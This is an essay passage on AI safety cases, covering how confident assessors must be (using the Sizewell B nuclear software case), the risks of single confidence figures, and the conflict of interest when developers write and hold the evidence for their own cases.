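Critics also object that safety cases rarely state how confident anybody is. The same problem arose outside AI at Sizewell B, the nuclear station behind Littlewood and Rushby's bound. Its software protection system was originally supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. Bishop and colleagues recount that the regulators then accepted 1 in 1,000, based on the quality of the development process and on analysis of the code. Extensive testing after the station was licensed supported that figure with high confidence, a rare case of a process-based judgement being checked afterwards. But at the time nobody could say how confident the assessors were in either number, or needed to be. A suggestion that British regulators require assessors to be "as confident as reasonably practicable" was not adopted.

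One reply is that a number can be worse than none. Littlewood and Wright kept their model deliberately simple and still failed to anticipate its strangest results. They warn that software that turns an expert's guesses into a single confidence figure can hide such results completely. For rare catastrophes, that figure would rest almost entirely on guesses. Feakins and colleagues accept qualitative arguments and expect many quantitative methods to struggle with systems as unpredictable as these. The sensible compromise is to quantify what can be counted, such as the agent's wrong proposals, and to publish *q* as a judgement with the name of the person who made it.

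The most serious objection to safety cases is that the developer writes the case, holds the evidence and gains from a favourable verdict. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that even with outside auditors, the public cannot confirm that the auditors examined the system now on sale or that the transcripts are complete. Tang contrasts this with operating systems, where outsiders can match each component against a published fingerprint. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute said that independent, government-approved regulators should also monitor and verify safety (KBC, *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*).

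Defenders can reply that nobody else knows the system well enough to write the case, and that a written argument gives an auditor specific claims to challenge. But a written argument helps only if the auditor can see the evidence and has the power to reject the argument. The owner of the invoice agent could let the vendor write the case but give the final say over the list of defeaters to the company's own auditor, who gains nothing if the agent is deployed.
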